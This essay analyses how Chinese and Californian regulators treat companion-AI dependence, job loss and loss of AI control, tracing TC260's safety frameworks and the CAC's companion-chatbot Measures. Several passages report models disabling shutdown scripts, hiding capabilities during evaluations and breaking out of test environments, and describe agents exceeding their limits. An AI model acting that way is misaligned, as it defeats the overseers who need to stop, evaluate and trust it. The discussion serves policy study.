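# Social alienation and existential risk as two framings of long-term AI harm in state regulation

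## The two framings and the terms they use

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence describe its long-run harm in two main ways. The first is slow damage to social life, as people come to depend on artificial companions, lose their jobs, or use their own judgement less. This can be called social alienation. The second is catastrophe, in which AI escapes human control or helps someone kill enormous numbers of people. The worst catastrophes are usually called existential risks. Some governments put both kinds of harm in one category and others separate them. This choice affects which harms end up in laws and which in strategy papers.

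Two Chinese texts from 2026 show how different the resulting rules can look. Since 15 July, companies in China may not provide minors with "virtual family members and virtual partners". Xin Yanyan, of a governance centre at Fudan University, quotes this wording in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The ban is part of the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with four other agencies. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, followed in September with its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes among its five principles that AI must always remain under human control.

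Both rules address long-term concerns. A CAC official cited minors' mental well-being as one reason for the companion rules, CGTN (2026) reported. Geopolitechs, in *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, interprets the final text as aimed at services that may foster long-term attachment or replace real relationships. TC260 is concerned that AI already shows signs of improving itself and may develop at a pace and in directions that people cannot foresee or control. The two rules otherwise have little in common. The ban specifies a product, a customer and a prohibited sale, so an inspector can check for violations, but there is no agreed test for whether AI as a whole remains under human control.

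### Alienation, and the parts of it that regulators use

In the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, Karl Marx used "alienation" to describe what happens to people who sell their labour. What they make belongs to someone else and becomes a foreign power over them, and their work becomes only a means of staying alive. Marx concluded that workers therefore also lose touch with the free, conscious making he considered distinctively human, and become strangers to one another. On the usual reading, alienation in this sense is a condition that doesn't depend on how workers feel, so even a cheerful worker could be fully alienated.

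To make alienation measurable by survey, the sociologist Melvin Seeman divided it into five states of mind in *On the Meaning of Alienation* (1959). Powerlessness is expecting that one's actions will not bring about the outcomes one wants. Meaninglessness is being unclear about what to believe, and normlessness is expecting that only socially disapproved means will work. Self-estrangement is doing things only for a later reward. Isolation is placing a low value on what one's society prizes, and Seeman expressly excluded from it the lack of warm social contact that worries regulators today.

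The difference between Marx's and Seeman's concepts of alienation matters for companion AI, meaning services that imitate a person and sustain an emotional relationship with the user. If a user says the chatbot makes life better, a survey based on Seeman's concept would probably find no alienation. Xin, whose argument is closer to Marx's, holds that users seem to enjoy a healing service while they hand over emotional data without pay and perform "emotional labor" for the company. Regulators have to decide whether contented users count as harmed.

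Xin also describes how dependence on a chatbot could weaken a user's judgement. The chatbot is available at any hour and rarely causes friction, so the user confides more. This reveals the user's vulnerabilities to the system, and its replies encourage longer and more intense use. Without anyone to disagree, the user may become less capable of self-reflection and end up in a closed loop that Xin calls "emotional solipsism". Xin proposes this mechanism on the basis of existing research and gives no figure for how many users reach the final stage.

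Chinese regulators have turned several of these parts (dependence, isolation and impaired judgement) into prohibited acts. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), providers must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, undermine users' real-world relationships, or use emotional manipulation to draw users into unreasonable decisions.

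The Measures do not cover loss of work, perhaps because the labour ministry did not sign them. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the Measures, lists the five signatories as the CAC, the state planning commission, and the authorities for industry, public security and market regulation. The World AI Conference's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), a diplomatic text, does call for a systematic response to AI's effect on employment and for protection of workers' rights and dignity. Its next numbered point covers security risks.

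"Social alienation" is mostly an umbrella term used by analysts and seldom a legal term. References to alienation tend to appear in commentary on the rules. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, said the draft Measures aim to keep AI from becoming a tool that "alienates human emotions". The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body, has written of people's capacity to resist "technological alienation". Neither phrase is specific enough to help an inspector much in checking compliance.

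California arrived at similar duties without drawing on Marx. An analysis for the California Assembly of an earlier version of the state's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, focused on emotional manipulation and on a Florida teenager who died by suicide after apparent encouragement from a chatbot. AGORA's text of *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires operators to give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human. The claim that a government "regulates alienation" is therefore always an inference from individual provisions.

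### Existential and catastrophic risk

The catastrophe framing has firmer definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can ever escape. Under both definitions, people can survive an existential catastrophe but cannot recover from it.

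Catastrophic risk is a looser term, and writers set different thresholds for it. In their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Milan Ćirković exclude an event with ten thousand deaths and include one with ten million. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, but they count everyone affected, not only those who die, and assume that recovery remains possible. Mass unemployment therefore qualifies under their definition, and they give it as an example, whereas a definition that counted only deaths would almost always exclude job loss.

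Grey and Segerie also reproduce a chart in which Bostrom sorts risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are in the corner where both are greatest. One teenager's dependence on a chatbot falls near the opposite corner. Some writers argue that many small harms could together add up to an existential risk, known as accumulative risk. The literature on extreme risk also has a concept similar to alienation, "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. In these scenarios, people stay safe and comfortable but have nothing left to do that a machine would not do better. Grey and Segerie cover them in an optional note.

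Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can lead to an existential catastrophe but doesn't have to, and people can also cause a catastrophe by misusing a system that works as they intend. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes between deviation, "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control, which helps avoid treating the term as a synonym for extinction.

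"Human control" also has a wider meaning in China. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points to an essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal. Taken at face value, she writes, the essay suggests the party is leaning towards an idea of control that covers preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power, whereas Western safety debates stress existential risk from superintelligence. Under this wider meaning, a chatbot that slowly takes over a teenager's decisions is already a control problem, so the two rules at the start of this section have more in common than they appear to.

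The choice of terms can also serve particular interests. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argue that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents US technology companies as both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. They say Europe speaks of ethics and trustworthy AI because that extends its expertise in data protection, while China calls AI safety a global public good. Their point about interests is fair, but it applies equally to China's wording. Their scheme also oversimplifies what governments do, since a US state has regulated companion chatbots and a Chinese committee writes about systems that refuse to shut down.

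### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Calling social alienation a near-term harm and existential risk a long-term one can be confusing, because writers use these terms inconsistently. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) cites one guide that defines near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. This confusion has affected debate about existential risk. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's case for existential risk, he cited survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon.

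Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the pair of labels with four dimensions, each of them a spectrum:

- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on possible effects much further ahead.
- Certainty: whether to focus on effects that are relatively certain and well understood or on more speculative ones.
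- Extremity: whether to focus on effects at all scales or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

These dimensions were devised to describe what researchers choose to work on. They apply to three of the harms that governments worry about roughly as follows.

| | Job loss | Companion dependence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems for some tasks; mass unemployment would probably take more advanced ones | Current chatbots are enough | Mostly more advanced systems, with early forms in current ones |
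| Impacts | Begins now, can last a working life | Begins now, duration unknown | Could begin soon or late, permanent at worst |
| Certainty | Some displacement under way, eventual size unclear | Individual cases on record, long-run effects uncertain | Incidents on record, extreme outcomes speculative |
| Extremity | From one worker to whole economies | Small in each case, large if very many people share it | Up to extinction |

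No column runs neatly from "near" to "long", and the entries for loss of control have shifted over time. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. TC260's framework, drawing on industry reports, now describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their capabilities during an evaluation, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. None of these incidents was an irreversible loss of control, but they do mean that its milder forms no longer belong with the speculative harms.

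The impacts dimension is of limited use here because it doesn't separate when a harm starts from how long it lasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone recognise this problem and ask whether injustices from today's algorithms might have long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. Such a harm would be long-term even though it starts now. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy, make the same point about Africa, where job displacement is already present while technological dependence and the locking-in of governance arrangements "are building up now". Dependence on AI companions could also start now and be long-term, if adolescents who practise intimacy with an endlessly agreeable partner carry the habit into adult life. Whether they do is an empirical question that can't be settled by classifying the harm as short-term or long-term.

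### Laws, standards, guidance and scientific reports

A government that takes a harm seriously still has to choose a policy instrument, and these differ greatly in force. Lawyers call binding instruments hard law and non-binding ones soft law.

Binding law creates duties and gives somebody the power to act on a breach. Under China's Interim Measures, officials can use that power to summon a company for a regulatory interview or fine it. California's SB 243 lets users sue for damages. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) attributes this difference to the two political systems.

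A technical standard sets out how companies can comply with a law. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI required outputs to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" but included no benchmark or testing procedure. Singer and Sheehan recount how TC260 filled this gap some months later with a document on testing training data and model outputs for illegal content. Such a standard may be formally advisory, but it can determine how demanding the law is in practice when a regulator relies on it.

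Guidance sorts risks and recommends measures but carries no penalties. TC260's safety frameworks are guidance, and they can inform later law. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, listed addiction to and dependence on anthropomorphic products as a risk; the CAC published its draft Measures that December and the final text the following April. Loss of control has moved less far toward law. In July 2026, Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (魏, 周 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, discusses that call alongside what China already has: a revised Cybersecurity Law that covers AI, special rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and standards on AI ethics.

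A scientific report turns scattered research into a factual baseline that every country can consult, which is how the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan describes the work of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The report is not binding, and governments debate how to respond to it in a separate forum. In the UN's case, this is a Global Dialogue open to all 193 member states.

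## How China's safety frameworks place both in one category

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is probably the clearest official attempt to put slow social damage and loss of control in one category. The committee has published a version every September since 2024. Since version 2.0, the shared category has been "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. It covers shrinking demand for labour, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the possibility that AI will compete with humanity for control. The English text of version 3.0 translates the same Chinese term as "secondary" and "derivative" in different headings.

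### Who writes the frameworks and what force they have

TC260 publishes the frameworks under its name, but other bodies help write them. China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0 under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0's acknowledgements include major research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, as Sheehan and Singer note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). For version 3.0, the official notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters. The CAC was therefore involved in both versions,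 although the drafting bodies changed.

None of the three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also guidance. But they expect China to turn its guidance into standards and regulation much faster. They have some evidence for this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan for the technical standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force.

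Guidance can also affect companies directly. In a state television interview republished as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared version 3.0 to a ruler. Although it is not compulsory, regulators can measure companies against it, so companies have a reason to check themselves first. Wen added that companies that follow it may earn more trust from users.

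The frameworks' intended audience affects how much weight their passages on human survival deserve, because passages written mainly for foreigners could be diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience is domestic, although the first two versions came with official English translations and version 1.0 was meant to implement a Chinese diplomatic initiative on AI. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 was also launched during Cybersecurity Week, at the opening in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

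### Version 1.0: two neighbouring ethical risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has two categories of risk, with thirteen entries in each. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and computing systems. Application risks come from the use of AI, and TC260 divided them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

Social order and uncontrollable AI are the last two entries on the list, under ethical risks, after an entry on discrimination and the "intelligence divide". In the entry on social order, TC260 expects AI to change the tools and relations of production, speed up the restructuring of industries and transform traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The entry on uncontrollable AI describes systems that acquire outside resources by themselves, replicate, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

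The first of these passages is more about stability than the people affected. It refers to workers who lose jobs to AI only indirectly, through changing "views on employment", and Sheehan and Singer call the reference to labour brief and ambiguous. Emotional dependence has no entry. The closest passages are in the guidelines at the end, where TC260 advises ordinary users to prevent addiction and excessive use among minors and asks service providers to prevent harm to users' mental health.

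A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one listed for uncontrollable AI is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency management and control measures. For social order, the table lists the same countermeasure and also the prevention of discrimination by filtering training data and checking outputs.

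Neither match is convincing. Emergency controls on the AI in a power grid will not change how people think about having children, and removing ethnic bias from training data will not prevent an industry from restructuring. The emergency measures fit uncontrollable AI better, but they apply to key sectors, and a self-replicating model might just as easily start in a developer's laboratory. Version 1.0 seems to put the two harms under one heading and give them the same countermeasure mostly because TC260 had not yet worked out a specific response to either.

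Version 1.0 also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense. Under real-world risks, TC260 lists it alongside degraded performance and interruptions as a problem that improper use or an outside attack might cause in a self-driving car or a medical system. Such a failure can kill people, but it doesn't require the AI to seek anything.

### Version 2.0: the derivative category

The derivative category was added in version 2.0, in 2025. The official text of version 1.0 has only the inherent and application categories. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and Wen both date the derivative category to the second version, but Geopolitechs attributes all three categories to the first. Geopolitechs' examples for version 1.0 include the electricity use of data centres and students who lose creativity by relying on AI. Neither is among that version's 26 entries, so the article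 probably applies the later categories to the earlier document.

ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it dates the emphasis on "trusted application" to 2024. Trusted application is not among the four governance principles in version 1.0. Version 2.0 added the principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, as Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (China Daily).

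SESEC, Jiang, and Sheehan and Singer describe the following risks in the new category:

- Employment: as capital, technology and data become more important in the economy, the value of labour falls, and demand for traditional labour declines markedly.
- Resources: disorderly construction of computing infrastructure speeds up the consumption of electricity, land and water.
- Bias: large-scale use of AI amplifies existing prejudice.
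- Education and innovation: reliance on AI tools could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity".
- Research ethics: wider access to biological information creates new ethical risks in fields such as genetics.
- Human-like AI: users become emotionally dependent on a product, and this dependence influences their behaviour.
- Social order: AI upends conventional views on employment, childbirth and education.
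- Loss of control: AI makes an unexpected leap in intelligence and competes with humanity for control.

The last two risks, disruption of the social order and loss of control, were already paired in version 1.0, before the category existed. TC260 kept much of their wording, including the sequence in which AI acquires resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Version 2.0 moved the pair out of a subdivision on ethics and placed it among more specific harms. Emotional dependence gained the most prominence, going from an implied concern in the guidelines to a risk in its own right.

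The harm TC260 identifies in the employment passage is falling demand for labour, which an economist of any school could measure. The passage uses Marxist vocabulary, with "forces and relations of production" and a contrast between capital and labour. But Marx's theory of alienation was about people who had work, and nothing in the passages Jiang quotes suggests that TC260 is worried about them.

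Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gives one rationale for the category in a commentary that appeared on the CAC's website. In Jiang's summary, Wang argues that earlier discussion of AI safety centred on familiar subjects such as harmful content, and that the new section extends it to social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival. The aim is to hold a "bottom line" of national security, social stability and the continuity of humankind. On this view, unemployment and runaway AI belong together because each could damage something the state has to preserve as a whole. That is a reason to watch both, but it doesn't imply that the same measures would help with both or that they are equally urgent.

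#### Countermeasures

Sheehan and Singer describe the core of version 2.0 as pairing specific risks with technical countermeasures. To address loss of control, TC260 proposes "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI adds human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision.

These measures depend on an identifiable system that somebody can stop. Unemployment has no such system behind it, because it results from the separate decisions of many employers, most of whom are using AI as its makers intended. Emotional dependence is an intermediate case, because a provider can switch off an AI companion, but the sudden loss could itself harm a user who has come to rely on it. Geopolitechs mentions a softer measure in the framework's safety guidelines, which is to advise users against overuse.

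TC260's countermeasures can also be vague. Its technical countermeasure for flaws that spread from open-source models into products built on them is for developers and others to assess those flaws more thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, though they consider it significant that TC260 acknowledges the risk at all in an official document. TC260 also names circuit breakers, but in the passages Sheehan and Singer quote, it doesn't specify who would trigger them, on what evidence, or how anyone would know that they work on a system capable of resisting.

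### Version 3.0: loss of control in several places

That last problem is no longer hypothetical. A box in version 3.0 describes the incidents in which models disabled shutdown scripts or hid their abilities. TC260 concludes there that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and the validity of safety evaluations. TC260 put the box under inherent risks, in an entry on models whose behaviour departs from expectations, rather than in the derivative category.

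TC260 introduces each of its three risk categories with a different description of AI. Inherent risks come from the defects and weak points of AI as an information technology. Application risks come from the misuse and abuse of AI as a tool for raising productivity. Derivative risks come from AI as a science that simulates, extends and expands human intelligence. In this role, AI affects social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms, and may even escape human control. This wording places social change and escape on one scale, with "even" marking escape as the far end.

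TC260 thus sorts risks by origin and does not consider severity at this stage. Origin explains some derivative risks well. People become attached to companion AI because it imitates a person, and AI might one day compete with people for control because it can plan and act as they do. Origin explains environmental damage less well, because data centres need electricity and water whether or not their software resembles a human mind. A large enough video service would need them too.

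This sorting also splits loss of control across three categories. TC260 treats a model's refusal to shut down as a technical defect. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) exceeds its limits and attacks a network while pursuing a legitimate goal, TC260 counts that as an application risk, and warns that serious cases could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. It classifies AI escaping human control in general as a derivative risk. These could be three stages of a single event in which a model evades its safeguards during a test, breaks into outside systems, and then can't be stopped.

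Social harm also appears in more than one place. Version 3.0 includes emotional dependence and manipulation under application risks, in an entry on embodied AI (robots and other AI with a physical body). The entry covers machines for companionship and nursing, and its other concerns include intrusion on users' bodies and uncertainty about who is responsible for accidents. Here dependence looks like a product-safety problem that causes psychological harm to an individual. The table below compares some of the places where the three versions raise each concern.

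| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and social order | Ethical risks of application | Derivative risks | Derivative risks, as effects on social structure |
| Emotional dependence | Guidelines on addiction and mental health | Derivative risks | Application risks of embodied AI |
| Loss of control | Ethical risks of application | Derivative risks, plus a new principle | Inherent, application and derivative risks, plus a principle |

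The scatter may be partly because Chinese writers have lacked an agreed definition of "loss of control". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no such definition in the context of AI, and observed that writers usually treat the term simply as the opposite of control. The glossary separates two dimensions. In the first, the thing itself stops working according to set rules or human wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first corresponds fairly well to the shutdown incidents under inherent risks, and the second to the escape from human control under derivative risks.

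Splitting the problem makes it easier to act on. An engineer can test now whether a model obeys a shutdown command, and a company can limit which systems an agent may access, whereas "AI escapes human control" gives neither of them much to act on. But someone who reads only the derivative category would miss the best-documented evidence. TC260's fifth principle partly makes up for this. It refers to agents whose behaviour gets out of control and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, whatever category a failure belongs to.

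No principle does the same for employment or emotional dependence. The opening principles have moved toward catastrophic risk in other ways too. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. In version 3.0, it added risks to human survival and development, and committed to studying common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. The preface to version 3.0 also states that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency. The newspaper summary of Thorbecke's opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) softens this to a trend that AI "may show".

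Most of the visible changes in 2026 concerned agents. Wen explains that agents and embodied AI now have their own sections because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their actions online can affect the physical world.

### Grading by application, intelligence and scale

The categories describe where a risk comes from, and a separate grading system, which TC260 introduced in version 2.0 and kept in version 3.0, rates how serious it is. The grade depends mainly on the setting in which people use the AI, the AI's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC lists five resulting levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Regulators are then supposed to match their measures to the level. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, describes a stronger emphasis on this matching as one of the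 changes in version 3.0.

Since the system applies to both kinds of harm, it could in principle show which of two very different products deserves more attention. Suppose one is a companion app with tens of millions of users and a fairly ordinary language model, and the other is a highly autonomous agent that a dozen engineers use to manage computer networks. The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 1 (low) to 5 (extremely serious).

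| | Companion app | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 3 | 3 |
| Level of intelligence | 2 | 5 |
| Scale | 5 | 1 |
| Result if the highest score decides | 5 | 5 |
| Result if the scores are averaged | 3.3 | 3 |
| Result if the scores are multiplied (maximum 125) | 30 | 15 |

The outcome depends almost entirely on how a regulator combines the dimensions. If the highest score decides, both products are at the top level, along with every other app that has enough users, which would make that level nearly useless. Averaging the scores puts both products in the middle and hides what is unusual about each. Multiplying them, as risk managers often do with likelihood and severity, gives the agent half the app's risk score only because few people use it.

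That last result is hard to defend. The number of users is a reasonable measure of scale for a companion, because the harm happens to its users, but an agent can also harm people who don't use it. In the incident from version 3.0, for example, a model broke out of its test environment and into real external systems. A regulator could fix this by defining scale as the number of systems an agent can reach. The agent's scale score might then rise from 1 to 4 or 5, and its product from 15 to 60 or 75.

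The level of intelligence is also difficult to measure. 央广网 quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describing a three-layer system: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. All three layers rely on tests. If some models deliberately perform worse when they detect an evaluation, as TC260 reports, an agent could receive too low a grade at all three layers.

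The companion app raises a different problem because its danger depends on how long people use it, how old they are and whether they recover when they stop. Age could count as part of the setting, but the three named dimensions don't include duration or reversibility. Both matter even more for loss of control, since permanence separates an existential catastrophe from other disasters. TC260 could still add both, because the three dimensions are only examples. The Chinese sentence on grading in version 3.0 ends its list with a word that means roughly "and so on".

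Version 1.0 had a simpler rule that would have handled the agent better. It proposed registering any AI system that either reached a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or operated in specific industries. A powerful agent would have qualified even with a single user. The companion app might not have needed registration, because popularity was not a condition.

How the grading works in practice will depend on later documents. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for it, and it wants sector regulators to adapt the system to their fields. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Adaptation by sector suits medicine or finance, where a regulator already exists. For companion apps, the CAC has taken on this role through the measures on human-like AI services. A general-purpose agent that both writes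 software and trades shares does not clearly belong to any sector, and a wrong grade could do the most harm for this kind of product.

### How experts interpret the frameworks

Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers extreme risk one of the most important updates in version 2.0. In a Chinese commentary quoted by Sheehan and Singer, he wrote that the framework brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, and gave as examples AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. According to Jiang, he added that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival and development.

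Hong uses "existential" to group the gravest risks from different parts of the document, which isn't how the frameworks sort them. Version 1.0 classed help with weapons as a real-world risk and uncontrollable AI as an ethical one. Version 2.0 describes the weapons problem as a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". Here "loss of control" has yet another meaning, referring to information and the people who misuse it. Hong's reading is good evidence that an influential Chinese scholar takes catastrophe seriously, but weaker evidence that the state does, because he was explaining the framework to the public and had no power to decide how regulators would apply it.

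CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology. This would help explain why TC260 can list a struggle for control of the world a few lines from a decline in demand for labour. Listing them together makes sense to someone who expects good administration to handle both risks, but looks much stranger if the first would end all administration.

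Sheehan and Singer ask how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. The list doesn't show this, so they look at what the Party has already made binding. They find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's AI regulations, with privacy, discrimination and effects on labour as secondary concerns. They don't expect this to change, but they take the new attention to open-source models, weapons and loss of control as a sign that officials are trying to prepare for large-scale risks.

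Past regulation is a better guide to priorities than the wording of a guidance document, but it overrepresents risks that governments already know how to regulate. When generative AI appeared, China already had a large system for censoring online content but nothing comparable for a model that resists shutdown. A shortage of binding rules on loss of control in 2025 could reflect low priority, or it could mean that nobody yet knew what such rules should require.

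Comments on version 3.0 suggest that the people who have to implement it still put technical work first. In 央广网's report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, identifies a need for regular professional testing of training data for contamination, open-source components for backdoors, and safety guardrails for strength. He also identifies a need for better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and privacy. Nobody quoted in the report mentions employment or emotional dependence. ChinaTechNews reports that Xi Jinping has used broader language, speaking of managing both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI.

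Sheehan and Singer also point to a political interest that could connect the two kinds of harm. They write that the Party fears losing its grip on information, AI's effects on work and education, and AI escaping human control, "and therefore the party's". A government worried about its hold on society has reason to fear both mass unemployment and runaway AI. The same interest might lead it to neglect harms that don't threaten its authority, such as loneliness among adults who are content with their chatbots.

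The one explicit ranking in the frameworks puts AI innovation first, rather than either harm. In version 1.0, TC260 pledged to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". In version 3.0, promoting AI innovation is still the first task, while preventing risk is the starting point and ultimate aim. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing was also giving development more weight than risk in practice.

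## What China has turned into binding rules

Emotional dependence is the derivative risk in TC260's frameworks that China has addressed most fully in law. It now has its own regulation, with fines. China has responded to job loss with an arbitration ruling under a general labour law and a series of official promises. It still has mostly guidance on loss of control.

### Companion AI: the draft and the final text

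The CAC's draft Interim Measures, published on 27 December 2025, covered any product that simulated human traits and interacted emotionally with people in China. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that nearly every public chatbot could fit this description. The final text of 10 April 2026, which Geopolitechs translates in full, covers only "continuous" emotional interaction. It exempts customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve such interaction.

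While the draft was under revision, Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor who commented on version 2.0, proposed a technical test for emotional interaction. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, a dialogue would count if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". A refund bot that detects a customer's anger and softens its replies would qualify by meeting the first two. The final text would normally exempt the bot because the contact ends with the refund and so is not continuous. But the Measures do not specify how often people must talk to a system before the interaction becomes continuous.

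Companies of any size must send a security assessment to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a companion service or add humanlike functions to an existing product. They must also send one when they pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment has to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. The binding rule is better designed than TC260's grading system on this last point, because it requires companies to report duration of use.

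If a user shows signs of overdependence, the provider must display a conspicuous reminder that the content is AI-generated. It must also give a reminder about the time to anyone who uses the service for more than two hours without a break. When a user develops extreme emotions, the provider must respond with soothing content and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must offer assistance and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

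The reminder is probably the weakest of these duties, because many dependent users already know they are talking to a machine. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, says in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026) that children may gradually stop caring whether the other party is a machine and care more about getting a response. Yao adds that a pop-up doesn't prove a platform has done its duty, since the product's design may still encourage dependence. The Measures do cover design in principle, because they bar providers from designing a service with the objective of replacing social interaction or controlling users' psychology.

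For minors, the final text is much stricter than the draft. Besides the ban on virtual partners and relatives, it requires a guardian's consent before children under 14 use any other humanlike service. Providers must also run a minors' mode in which guardians can block particular characters and limit spending. The table compares the main provisions of the two texts.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
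|---|---|---|
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings only |
| Stated intention of suicide | A person takes over the conversation | Provider offers assistance and calls contacts |
| Dependence | Provider assesses users' emotions and degree of dependence | Provider warns users who show signs of it |
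| Two hours of use | Reminder to pause | Reminder about time spent |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The CAC and its partner agencies thus tightened the rules on minors and penalties, and loosened several that would have required companies to add staff or limit their use of data. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the rule on training data would be loosened, since almost all the companies train their models on conversations with users. Human takeover would have added costs, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum warned that it could also make a crisis worse by suddenly bringing a stranger into a conversation the user thought was private.

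The fines are small for large companies. The maximum is about $29,000, and fines above 100,000 yuan apply only when someone's life or health has been harmed. A much bigger threat is an order to stop the service, which regulators can issue when a provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Where another law already sets a penalty, that penalty applies instead.

### Enforcement since July

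The rules had their largest effect before any penalty. Tencent removed custom agents from its Yuanbao assistant in June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would do the same by the 15th (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). These agents were characters, tutors or companions with fixed personas, many built by users. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) adds that Doubao gave users three months to move their data to a sister app, and that other chatbot services reported an influx of users.

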